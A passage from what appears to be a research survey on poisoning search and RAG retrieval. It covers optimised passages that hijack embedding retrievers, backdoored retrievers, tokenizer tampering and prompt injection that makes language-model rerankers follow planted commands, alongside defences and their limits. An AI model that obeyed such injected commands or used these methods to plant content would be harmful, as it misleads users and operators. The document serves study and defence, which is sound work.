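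Even so, a better attack would probably not have changed the overall result. The groups averaged about 2,700 queries each. If a passage needs four of a query's words to rank well, a 50-word passage can cover only about a dozen queries that share no words. Adding passages extends the attacker's reach only in proportion to the words added. The control is therefore reasonable evidence that BM25 resists attacks on a broad range of unknown queries.

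The control is not evidence about a query the attacker knows, because the program looked for the text with the best average over thousands of queries, which is very different from the best text for one. When Sung and colleagues targeted one query at a time by copying it, BM25 put a planted document in the top ten for every SciFact query. The control also leaves open the case where all the queries share a rare word, such as a product name. A BM25 attacker could include that name and a few words that often accompany it, but would compete with every genuine page about the product.

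### Three levels of knowledge about the queries

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025) tested this middle case and the two extremes on embedding models. Its attack, GASLITE, uses the same average-query objective as Zhong and colleagues' attack but searches for words more efficiently. It replaces several tokens in each round and checks that the finished text still splits into the same tokens when the search engine reads it. Every planted passage opens with the attacker's message, followed by about 100 optimised tokens. Writing one passage takes just under an hour on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

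The researchers tested GASLITE on nine popular models, using the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO, and counted how often a planted passage reached the top ten. In the easiest setting, the attacker targets a single query and knows it in full. A passage planted for each of the 50 test queries ranked first on all nine models. With the model E5, a genuine answer to a query about the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse had a cosine similarity of 0.905 to the query, while the planted passage reached 0.976. Adding the query to the attacker's message without optimisation was enough to reach the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the model, so optimisation helped but was often unnecessary.

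In the middle setting, the attacker knows only the topic of the queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, including Harry Potter, vaccines, mortgages and the iPhone, each with between 116 and 494 real queries. They used half the queries to write ten passages and the other half to test them. In the hardest setting, they wrote 100 passages from 25,000 queries on many subjects and tested them on about 7,000 new queries.

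| Model | Scoring | One topic, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages | Any subject, 100 ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 100.0% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Contriever-ms | Dot product | 99.9% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 79.0% | 18.6% | 81.1% |
| E5 | Cosine | 70.4% | 9.5% | 47.1% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 61.0% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Dot product | 55.6% | 5.7% | 18.5% |
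| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 45.0% | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 37.9% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| all-mpnet | Cosine | 26.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

On six of the nine models, ten planted passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on a topic. This is the most worrying result in the table, because propagandists and marketers usually want to target a topic. The attack sometimes worked about as well when the researchers replaced real queries with about 250 per topic that a language model had invented.

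Stuffing the passage with sample queries worked fairly well against a single known query but mostly failed against a topic. With one planted passage, it reached the top ten for none of the queries on eight of the nine models, and for 16.4% of them on Contriever. A list of questions about Harry Potter's actors, films and publisher is not especially close to a new question about Harry Potter. Ben-Tov and Sharif also had a language model summarise the top results for the sample queries and added the summary to the message, which is close to what an ordinary author might do. With ten passages on E5, this reached 18% of the Harry Potter queries and 2% of the mortgage queries, compared with 81% and 72% for GASLITE. Using the model's weights therefore gave the attacker an advantage that imitating successful pages did not.

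The attack was much weaker on general queries. For all but the two Contriever models, 100 passages reached the top ten for 0.5% to 18.6% of these queries. Success also depended on the collection. With E5, 100 passages succeeded on 45.4% of queries against Natural Questions, compared with 9.5% on MS MARCO. With MiniLM, they succeeded on only 3.7% of queries against Natural Questions.

Newer models were also vulnerable. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the topic test on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the small Alibaba model that ranked Mars first for the Red Planet query, and on Stella, which is also built on a language model. Ten passages reached the top ten for 43.0% of queries with Qwen3, 20.3% with Stella and 53.5% with a third recent model, GTE-ModernBERT. For a single known query, optimisation had no benefit on Qwen3. Adding the plain query to the message ranked it first 98% of the time, compared with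 96% for GASLITE.

### A chat application and an invented phone

To test the passages in working software, Ben-Tov and Sharif used OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application that answers questions from a user's own files. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books and kept the default settings, which used MiniLM for retrieval. They then inserted the ten Harry Potter passages from the earlier test at random places in the first book. These contained a sentence calling Potter a self-absorbed hero who doesn't deserve fame. The researchers had written the passages to match web queries, without using the books. The application also split the text into its own chunks, often mixing a planted passage with the surrounding story.

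The application included planted text in the three chunks it gave the language model, GPT-4o-mini, for 13 of 20 questions about Potter's character. Seven of the 20 answers were negative about him. When the researchers inserted the sentence without the optimised words, the application retrieved it for only one question and never gave a negative answer. These results are rough because there were only 20 questions. But the passages worked even though the collection was new and MiniLM was among the most resistant models in the main test.

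In a second case, about shopping, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand and wrote an absurd advertisement boasting that the phone deletes its owner's most important photos. They added 200 passages promoting real brands to MS MARCO and tested E5 on queries from people looking for a phone. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results, but ten optimised versions did for 76.2% of the held-out queries. The iPhone, whose keywords occur in about 115,000 passages, appeared in the top ten for 75.0%.

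### Why some models are easier to poison

Part of the difference between models comes from how they score passages. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of a passage's vector, whereas the dot product also depends on its length, so an attacker can use a very long vector to make up for a mediocre direction.

When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked the query about Cassidy's horse on Contriever-ms, the planted passage scored 4.29, compared with 1.97 for the genuine answer and 2.36 for the query against itself. Under cosine similarity, no passage could score higher than an exact copy of the query.

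Zhong and colleagues tested the effect by capping the length of every passage vector. A cap of 1.75 cut the success rate of 50 adversarial passages on Contriever from 99.4% to 0.6%. It also made ordinary search slightly worse, lowering the share of queries with a correct passage in the top 20 from 56.7% to 53.4%. Much of the field's most frequently quoted result therefore depends on Contriever allowing very long vectors.

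Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product models are generally more vulnerable than cosine models, but their evidence for this is weaker. The two Contriever models account for much of the gap. ANCE and multi-qa-mpnet also use the dot product, yet both resisted the attack better than the cosine models Arctic and E5 in the topic test. The researchers leave open why the attack can produce very long vectors on some dot-product models but not others.

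How a model's embeddings cluster may also matter. Some models spread texts out in all directions, while others place them all in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated texts get similar embeddings. In the single-query test, the attacker's message alone, which was unrelated to the queries, had an average cosine of 0.69 with them on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM. The average of the queries is close to each of them if they all lie in a narrow cone, as in the first toy example, but close to very few if they are spread out.

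The last column of the table supports this explanation. It shows results for 100 artificial points that Ben-Tov and Sharif placed exactly at the averages of 100 groups of queries, without writing any passages. On MiniLM, these ideal points reached the top ten for only 1.3% of general queries, so better wording would hardly help an attacker who follows this strategy. The figure was 47.1% on E5 and 81.1% on Arctic, far above what the actual passages achieved. Some of the apparent resistance of those two models therefore comes from the difficulty of finding the right words, and a better search program could reduce that resistance.

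The link between clustering and vulnerability is still only a correlation across a few models, and Ben-Tov and Sharif leave the question of causation to later work.

Universal passages are deliberately created hubs. In high-dimensional spaces, hubs are the few points that turn up among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of queries. Search specialists knew about this problem before anyone exploited it. *HypRAG* (2026) attributes it to documents near the centre of the embeddings, which are fairly close to everything.

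An operator's choice of embedding model can make search much harder to poison with little loss of search quality, but standard quality scores don't show which models are more vulnerable. E5 and all-mpnet are about equally good at ordinary search on MS MARCO, with nDCG@10 of 0.418 and 0.397, yet ten poisoned passages reached 70.4% of topic queries on E5 and 26.5% on all-mpnet.

### Filters and the attacks that adapt to them

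Because the planted text is gibberish, an obvious defence is to measure how well a language model predicts each passage and reject the least predictable ones. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. But an attacker who expects the filter can optimise for fluency as well. When Ben-Tov and Sharif did this against E5, the attack kept most of its success after filtering. The adapted passages read like rambling prose, and a human moderator would probably still notice them.

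Filtering by vector length worked better. Against Contriever-ms, an attack adapted to keep its vectors short reached the top ten for 9.6% of topic queries, down from nearly all of them, because the model's vulnerability came mostly from long vectors. The filter does not help models that already use cosine similarity.

A third approach is to look for the hubs. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe a filter that compares each new document with about 5,600 sample queries before indexing it, and holds it back if it would enter the top ten for too many of them. With the threshold set to stop 1% of ordinary documents, the filter caught every artificial hub in the main test, including those aimed at one topic. When the researchers turned the hubs into text, it caught 91% on average. With E5-large, the most tightly clustered of five models, it caught only 58% of the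 topic hubs. It also stopped 86% of the natural hubs, which are genuine documents that happen to match many queries, so someone would have to review those by hand.

This filter catches passages that match many queries, so an attacker can evade it with passages that match few. In *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), Pathak and Sharma planted ten documents for each target query, all relevant to little else. Each document was ordinary text, with the query's terms followed by a false claim. All ten passed the filter and took the top ten places, and a language model given these results repeated the claim for 88% of the target queries.

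At best, a hub filter makes embedding search about as resistant to attack as BM25 already was. Broad attacks become difficult, but attacks on a known query remain easy. Pathak and Sharma could not close that gap by inspecting documents more carefully on arrival. Their best classifier caught 4.2% of the attacks when allowed to flag 1% of legitimate uploads, because ten planted documents about one narrow question look much like ten legitimate ones. A detector that also accounted for the demand for each query caught all of the attacks at the same false-positive rate, but it works only once the documents are in the index and people are searching.

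## Weights, stand-ins and training data: what a poisoner needs from the embedding model

Zhong and colleagues used the weights of the models they were attacking to write passages that rank for hundreds of queries, as did Ben-Tov and Sharif. An outsider attacking a live service may not know which model it runs or be able to get its weights, so who can carry out these attacks depends on how well they work without those weights.

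### Eight models, with and without their weights

Li and colleagues tested this on eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They used a faster version of Zhong and colleagues' attack to generate 50 nonsense passages against each model, then planted them in collections of millions of passages. The table shows how often at least one of the 50 reached the top 20 results for queries the attack had not used.

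| Model | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever was again unusually easy to poison, and most of the newer models were much harder. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models seem to be safer. On HotpotQA, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of queries with the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.0% with the largest. The attack failed completely against GTE, but nobody outside its developers can say why because they have not documented how they trained it.

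The attack rarely worked without the target model's weights. Li and colleagues tested the passages written against each model on the other seven, and every pairing affected fewer than 1% of queries, even with Contriever as the target. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* had found similar results among seven older models, where most transfers scored 0.0%. The highest figure, 8.9%, came from passages written against Contriever-ms and tested on Contriever, its parent model.

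These results do not show that the newer models are safe, because the attack is older than GASLITE and targeted queries on every subject at once. GASLITE, targeting one topic at a time, reached the top ten for roughly half the queries on the smallest Qwen3 model and on GTE-ModernBERT, another model in the GTE family. Li and colleagues also did not train stand-ins, local models that imitate the target, because training good ones for several large models was too expensive and poor ones would have made the targets look safer than they were.

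Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was. The replication cut the time to write one passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same graphics card by aiming at the average of a batch of queries instead of scoring each one. The 2023 results may also have understated the danger to Contriever-ms. When the replicators ran the original code, a single passage reached the top 20 for 48.4% of Natural Questions queries, compared with the published 0.5%, which they suspect is a typo.

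### Attacking without the queries

The attacks so far also rely on a large sample of real queries, which search companies rarely share. The replication replaced the average query with the average of a group of passages from the collection. On both versions of Contriever, planted passages equal to 0.01% of the collection reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries in two small collections. The same method had little effect on DPR.

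Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also attack without queries, but they change the embeddings instead of searching for replacement words. Their attacker needs the encoder's weights and a document that already ranks well. The attacker tries to produce nonsense text with an embedding close to that document's, so that a user finds something useless near the top of the results.

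The attacker first trains a second network to turn the encoder's output back into text. This works because the encoder produces a vector for every token before it condenses them into one for the whole document. On unfamiliar text, the second network recovered about 99% of the tokens. For each target document, the attacker then trains a small third network to alter these vectors, by minimising

$$L=\text{MSE}(\tilde e,e)-\min(\text{CE},\,5)$$

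MSE is the average squared difference between the altered vectors $\tilde e$ and the originals $e$, so a low value keeps the new document close to the old one. CE, the cross-entropy, increases as the decoded words depart from the original words. The cap of 5 stops the network from changing words endlessly and making the document less close to the original. Finally, the attacker decodes the altered vectors into text.

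Producing one document took about two minutes, roughly a quarter of the time the accelerated word-replacement method needed. The text was also much more predictable to a language model, which makes it harder to filter. But the method reached the top ten less often. Against the SimLM retriever, it succeeded for 32% to 50% of queries, depending on the collection, compared with 45% to 77% for word replacement. The test also somewhat favored the attacker, because the researchers chose each target document by running a test query and taking the top result.

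The paper's main success measure makes the attack look stronger, because it counts a planted document as a success whenever it outranks the lowest-ranked relevant one. Queries in TREC DL 2019, one of the six collections, have an average of 95 relevant documents. In that collection, even text decoded from randomly disturbed vectors succeeded by this measure for 73.5% of queries, though it reached the top ten for only 2.3%.

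The researchers also tested the documents on four other ranking models. The documents transferred better than the word-replacement passages on most collections, but the best results came from a baseline that replaced 30% of the original document's tokens at random. Because that baseline kept most of a relevant text, the results suggest that ordinary relevance carries over between models, while nonsense tuned to one model's weights mostly does not.

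### Training a stand-in

An attacker who can send queries to a search system can use the results to train a stand-in for its embedding model. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes a system that shows only its top ten results. The attacker submits a query, then submits each of the ten returned documents as a new query, which yields up to 100 documents. The attacker then trains a small BERT model to place the original query closer to its top ten results than to the other documents. The attacker can compute this model's gradients and uses it to edit a page they want to promote. The attack joins the page to a real document on the query's subject, then swaps in synonyms that bring the combined text closer to the query.

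On web documents from MS MARCO, 35.2% of the pages edited using the stand-in reached the top ten, against 38.8% with the target's real weights. The stand-in was therefore almost as effective, though the conditions were favourable because the target was itself built on BERT. Part of the result also came from matching the query's words. In the paper's main comparison, replacing some of a page's words with words from the query, which requires no model, put 23.0% of pages in the top ten, against 36.1% for the full attack.

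Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *VerTox*, trained small language models to write passages that rival genuine ones, using SimLM, run locally, as a stand-in for the target's embedding model. They gave the models 3,000 pairs of a query and a genuine relevant passage. The training rewarded a model when SimLM scored its passage near or above the genuine one and when its passage contradicted the genuine one's facts. It penalised copying the query. A trained model can write a passage for a new query without further optimisation.

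Huang and colleagues report near-perfect success against several other rankers, including a commercial embedding model from Cohere whose weights are private. They use the same lenient success measure as Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas, so "near-perfect" does not mean that almost every passage came first. The transfer is still plausible, because the passages are fluent, stay on the subject and look like answers, and every good ranker learns to score text with those qualities highly. The attacker has to know the query and the page that currently ranks first, but anyone can find that page by searching.

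A stand-in can also help to bury a page. In *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can add a few words to a document, as a Wikipedia editor or forum commenter might, but has no access to the search model, the collection or the queries. A language model invents likely queries, and the attacker searches for added words that minimise

$$\max_{S}\ \text{sim}\big(g(d'),g(S)\big)$$

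where g is the stand-in, d' is the altered document and S ranges over the invented queries. The attack thus pushes the document away from whichever query is still closest. Between steps, it rewrites the queries to move them back towards the document, so that the added words have to work against more than the original guesses.

This should transfer more easily than promotion, because the document only has to end up outside its topic. The paper's proof assumes that the target model places texts on one topic close together and away from other topics. Under that assumption, a model that separates topics better is easier to attack this way. Li, Cao and colleagues report that the same added words worked against several retrievers built on language models.

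An attacker can do without the weights or a stand-in if the model's owner returns exact embeddings, because the attacker can then measure how close each draft is to the target queries. OpenAI, for example, keeps the weights of text-embedding-3-small private but returns the embedding of any text a customer submits. *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for optimising text against models, includes an attack that uses only this service. It tries different wordings and keeps those whose embeddings move closer to the average embedding of the target queries.

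### Who benefits from published weights?

Publishing a model's weights gives attackers their most precise tool, but it also lets outsiders find weaknesses. Li and colleagues could compare eight models only because they could run them all. An operator can repeat such tests before installing an open model, but a customer of a closed service would need the owner's help to run a gradient-based attack.

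Access to the weights also makes some defences possible. Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and Kanoulas wrote 7,000 adversarial documents and retrained SimLM to treat them as wrong answers. The retraining cut attack success by an average of only 7.9% in relative terms, but did not harm ordinary search. *ProGRank* (2026) describes a defence that uses gradient signals from the retriever to adjust the scores of the passages it has fetched, without changing the model or the documents.

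An operator can also download a published model and train it further in private. In the replication, passages written against Contriever reached the top 20 of its further-trained version, Contriever-ms, for at most 0.5% of queries. Passages written against Contriever-ms itself succeeded over 90% of the time. So private training seems to remove most of the risk from ready-made nonsense passages, but not the risk from an attacker who trains a stand-in for the private model. It also prevents outsiders from recomputing a live system's scores.

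Keeping an embedding model's weights private protects best against nonsense passages aimed at many queries. It protects much less against a fluent page written for a known query, which is also the hardest kind to tell from honest content. When the threat is a page like that, withholding the weights mainly deprives auditors of tools.

### Splitting documents and reranking

Most of these experiments cover only the first search stage. Many RAG systems also split documents into short pieces, called chunks, and rerank the chunks they retrieve. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested three published attacks with and without these steps. They counted an attack as successful only when the language model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Across three question sets and six language models, the attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time with retrieval alone, and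 12% to 37% of the time with chunking and reranking.

Splitting a planted document into chunks can put the false claim in a different chunk from the words that match the query. With chunks of 128 characters, roughly 20 words, the best chunk of a planted document typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the query. Rerankers then favour passages that make sense alone and answer the question, which many chunks of an attack document don't.

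The protection disappeared when the researchers designed an attack for the full pipeline. GPT-4o first drafts a self-contained passage that answers the query falsely. The attack then replaces individual words to raise the passage's retriever and reranker scores, averaged over several chunk sizes and randomly shifted chunk boundaries. It succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the same pipelines, and still succeeded 65% to 86% of the time against four defences designed for RAG systems.

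The attacker in this test lacked the target's weights but had either reranking models of the same type or access to the target reranker's scores. Public search services seldom show such scores. When the researchers optimised for retrieval alone, success fell to 14.2% in one setting, so most of the gain came from preparing for the later stages. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about how much each part of the attack contributed, which is a reason not to rely on the finer breakdown.

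Wei and colleagues' edited pages, which were not written with a reranker in mind, also did badly at this stage, with only 8.2% finishing in the top ten of the reranker's list of 100. Reranking is thus a useful filter against attacks that ignore it, but operators whose system is widely known to use a reranker should expect attackers to adapt.

### Adding BM25 as a second check

Nonsense built from gradients usually contains few of the query's words, so combining dense retrieval with BM25 looks like a natural defence. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested it with

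$$\text{score}=\alpha\,\hat v+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b$$

where $\hat v$ and $\hat b$ are the vector and BM25 scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for the query. With α at 0.7, a planted passage with a perfect vector score and no matching words gets 0.70. A genuine page with 0.8 for meaning and 0.9 for words gets 0.83 and ranks above it.

Each attack used two documents, one that looked harmless and one with malicious instructions, and both had to reach the top five results for the attack to succeed. The collection was about 68,000 posts from a computer-security forum. Thornton also counted how often an attack both succeeded and was "stealthy", meaning its documents rarely appeared for harmless queries.

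| Attack | Search | Both documents retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-built | Vectors only | 38% | 6% |
| Gradient-built | Vectors and BM25 | 0% | 0% |
| Built for vectors and BM25 together | Vectors and BM25 | 100% | 20–44% |

Hybrid retrieval stopped all 50 attacks at each of three weightings when the attacker ignored BM25. An attacker who optimised for both keyword and semantic search got both documents retrieved in all 25 trials. Thornton calls this a partial circumvention and cites the 20–44% figure, but that figure includes the stealth requirement. By the same standard, the original attack succeeded only 6% of the time with no defence. The comparison is rough because the joint attack was tested on a sample of only 2,000 documents, but it gives no sign that hybrid retrieval resists an attacker who prepares for it.

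The defence also failed on a second collection, 2,000 Wikipedia articles, where the attack that ignored BM25 got both documents retrieved every time, whether or not the search used BM25. Thornton counts those attacks as failures because the planted documents also appeared for harmless queries, but that matters only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

Adding BM25 therefore gives some protection against passages written purely for embeddings, but Sung and colleagues' hybrid results showed that it gives none against passages that copy the query. Li and colleagues left BM25 out of their poisoning tests because it has no learned weights to attack, so their study cannot show how keyword and embedding search compare.

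### Steering through the model itself

All of these attacks leave the ranking model unchanged. Training-data poisoning instead makes the model itself favour certain passages.

*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) demonstrates a backdoor triggered by grammar mistakes. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to match queries containing such mistakes with planted passages. These passages often reach the top results when a query contains a mistake, but almost none appear when it doesn't, so an operator testing the model with well-written questions would see nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't have to control what people type, because ordinary users make these mistakes on their own. People writing in a second language might therefore see more of the planted text than others.

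The planted passages made up only 0.048% of the searchable collection. The attacker must also alter the training data, which that figure does not count. This makes the attack harder to arrange than ordinary corpus poisoning, but the attacker does not have to write a passage for each query or topic. The paper also found that training the retriever on "hard negatives", passages that resemble a correct answer but are wrong, strengthened the backdoor. Developers often train on these passages to improve retrievers.

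Another possible target is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and looks up a number for each. Zhong, Wu and Honda (2024), in *Deep Learning Based Dense Retrieval*, describe their experiment as tokenizer poisoning, but they tested something milder by adding a random number from 0 to 9 to some of the token numbers in each query. This turned "double cheeseburger" into "assembly sometimeburger". Average nDCG@10 fell by 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the model, when 5% of tokens were exposed to this noise, and by 0.13 to 0.21 when 20% were.

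Random noise makes search worse without favouring anyone, but a deliberately altered tokenizer could favour one brand, for example by giving its name the same number as a rival's so that the model could no longer tell the two names apart. The attacker would need control of the tokenizer file that the operator installs, but no training data. The change would be easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because people can read a tokenizer's vocabulary and compare it with the original.

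These methods give power mainly to the model's supplier. Anyone who can add examples to a public training set, or persuade operators to download a modified copy of a popular model, could gain some of that power. BM25 has no comparable weak point, since an operator can read its formula and check its settings. An operator can verify that a downloaded model matches the supplier's published file, but that does not show what the supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's data, trained it to rank higher.

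## Text that instructs the ranker: attacks on language-model rerankers

The attacks described so far change how closely a text matches a query. When the reranker is a language model, a page author can also try prompt injection, which means planting instructions to the model in the page's text. The model receives the operator's instruction, the query and the candidate documents as one input. It is trained to follow instructions, and nothing in that input reliably separates the operator's instruction from a similar sentence in a document.

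BM25 treats an injected command as a few extra words that probably don't match the query, and an embedding model blends it into the page's vector. A language model that follows instructions may obey the command. Writing it requires no gradients, programming or access to the weights. The command doesn't have to mention the query, so an author could paste the same sentence into every page of a site. Ben-Tov and Sharif, by contrast, needed the embedding model's weights to build passages that match many queries.

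### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Language-model rerankers compare documents in several ways. In pairwise ranking, the model picks the more relevant of two documents, and the engine combines many such choices into a ranking. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best document from a small group. In listwise ranking, it orders a whole list.

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, tested two kinds of command under all three methods. Both use a distinctive marker that the attacker places in the page. The first tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage contains the marker. The second tells the model that whichever passage contains the marker counts as the most relevant.

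Redefining relevance is a more practical attack than replacing the task, which requires the attacker to know roughly what form of answer the operator's prompt specifies, such as the letter A or B. Qian and colleagues attribute both attacks to two weaknesses: the model fails to separate a document's content from instructions, and it drops its original criteria when instructions conflict.

### How often the models obeyed

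Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated these experiments and extended them to more models. They ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking method and attack. In each trial, the model first judged two or four unaltered passages. The researchers then added the command to a passage the model had not chosen and asked again. An attack succeeded if the model now chose that passage or ranked it first.

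The table shows success rates on TREC-DL 2019, a set of web queries with human relevance grades, when the command came at the end of the passage.

| Model | Task replaced, pairwise | Task replaced, setwise | Relevance redefined, pairwise | Relevance redefined, setwise | Relevance redefined, listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 88.9% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
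| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 94.9% | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.0% | 5.3% | no valid output |

Larger models were mostly more vulnerable, especially to attacks that redefined relevance. This may be because a model has to be fairly capable to apply a new definition. One exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters. Attacks that redefined relevance succeeded in 75% of its pairwise trials, compared with 3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

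Flan-T5, an older Google model, almost never followed the instructions in the text it was ranking. It has a separate encoder that processes the whole input in both directions before the model generates any output, whereas the other models process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that this design protects Flan-T5. But it was the only model family in the test with this design, so the cause could equally be its training.

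The commands generally worked better on short documents. Among the specialised collections the researchers also tested, the attacks succeeded most often on one whose entries average 50 words. They succeeded less often on a collection of arguments averaging 292 words, where the command makes up a smaller part of the model's input.

### An entire candidate list under attack

Yin and colleagues then measured the damage to a complete ranking. BM25 found the candidates, and a language model reordered the top 100, picking the best of four documents at a time. The table gives nDCG@10 on TREC-DL 2019, where BM25 alone scores 0.506.

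| Reranker | No attack | Task replaced, command at end | Task replaced, command at start | Relevance redefined, command at end | Relevance redefined, command at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.622 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.252 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.204 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

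Without an attack, Qwen3-14B raised the score of BM25's ranking from 0.506 to 0.746. Under the strongest attack, the score fell to 0.140, so the operator would have done far better with no reranker. The larger models also lost a greater share of their quality. Averaged over the four attacks, the loss was 52% for Qwen3-1.7B, 74% for Qwen3-14B and 80% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Yin and colleagues got these scores by putting the command into every candidate that human judges had graded irrelevant and leaving the relevant ones untouched. To do this on the web, an attacker would have to control dozens of unrelated pages and know which of them the judges would reject. The researchers say that such conditions are unlikely in practice.

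A single page does much less damage, even if the reranker always follows its command. If the top ten results are all equally relevant and an irrelevant page takes first place, pushing out the tenth result, nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.78. The drop to 0.140 therefore shows how completely commands can override a reranker's ordering, but it is little evidence of what one author could do to a search engine. The 4,096-trial tests are better evidence of that, because only one passage in each trial carried the command.

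Those tests used short passages, however. Qian and colleagues also tested full web pages, using ten queries on popular topics and the top ten Google results for each. They added the command to the end of the page that the model had ranked last. With Llama-3-8B, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places, depending on how the ranking prompt was worded. With the larger Llama-3-70B, it rose by 0.8 to 2.3 places. Ten queries are too few for a firm conclusion, but the command had less effect on full pages than on short passages, and in this test the larger model was less affected.

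### Getting one page as far as the reranker

All of these tests assume that the page with the command is among the candidates. But adding a command changes the page, and the first search stage may then rank it lower. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured this with Amazon product listings. BM25 or an embedding model selected ten products, and Qwen3-8B reranked them and then recommended three of the top five. For each query, the researchers attacked the listing that the reranker had originally put in tenth place.

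The table averages the results for the two first-stage methods. The third column shows how often the model recommended the product when the researchers guaranteed it a place among the ten candidates, as earlier studies had done. In the last column, the product was a candidate only if the first-stage method retrieved its edited listing.

| Text added to the listing | Still among the ten candidates | Recommended, place guaranteed | Recommended, full pipeline |
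|---|---|---|---|
| Open command | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Text refined by a tree search | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Invented reviews | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Step-by-step argument for the product | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Three kinds of gradient-built text | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The open command lost most of its effect before reaching the reranker. Its words were unrelated to the query and diluted the listing, so the listing dropped out of the candidate set in about four cases out of ten. The argument did slightly better in the full pipeline because it repeated the shopper's query several times, which raised its first-stage score. A command therefore needs ordinary text that matches the query alongside it to work.

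The 15% may be too low for other systems. Many engines rerank about 100 candidates, and a diluted page is more likely to stay in a list of 100 than in a list of ten. The figure may also be too high, because the researchers chose Qwen3-8B partly for being easy to attack, and live shops also use sales figures and ratings that a seller can't simply write into a listing. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports that plain prompt injection succeeded in 2% to 10% of cases in a test of small rerankers that only score relevance.

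### Persuasion without a command

The two most successful texts in the table come from an attack called CORE, in which a language model writes a sales argument for the target product and revises it up to five times, stopping once the ranker puts the product first. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used CORE against GPT-4o-mini on lists of about ten products or web pages. Without an attack, the target was in the top three for 16.5% of queries. A step-by-step argument raised that share to 47.0%, and invented reviews raised it to 66.7%.

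In one example, a listing for a car hose rose from tenth place to first after someone added text describing a customer who had tried several brands, named two rivals and explained why each was worse. The text contained no instruction to the ranker. It might also convince a human shopper, which makes it hard to distinguish manipulation from advertising.

Other attacks use the ranker's weights to choose the words. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, built text one token at a time, favouring tokens that raised the product's rank and read naturally. With 30 added tokens, cameras reached an average rank of 3.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 5.5 the researchers would expect without an attack. The search checks rank and fluency but not truth, and one of its best results included the claim that a book called *The Lost Expedition* had won the Pulitzer Prize.

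The same text worked almost as well on three other small open models, with average ranks of 3.3 to 3.9. On GPT-5.1, the average was 5.76, no better than the baseline of 5.5, though Xing and colleagues call this partial effectiveness. Their method also tended to produce the same stock phrases for different products, which an operator could find by searching for duplicates across listings.

Studies like these are hard to compare because each uses its own products, prompt and scoring method. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Bench*, ran 15 methods on the same 729 targets and found that the choice of evaluation script alone could change a method's measured gain fivefold. They measured gains as a share of the most places a page could climb. Three gradient-based methods, including the one by Xing and colleagues, gained only 0.01 to 0.03 on Llama-3.1-8B, even though they used that model's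 weights. The six best rewriting styles gained 0.08 to 0.13, or about one place in a list of ten, without access to the ranker.

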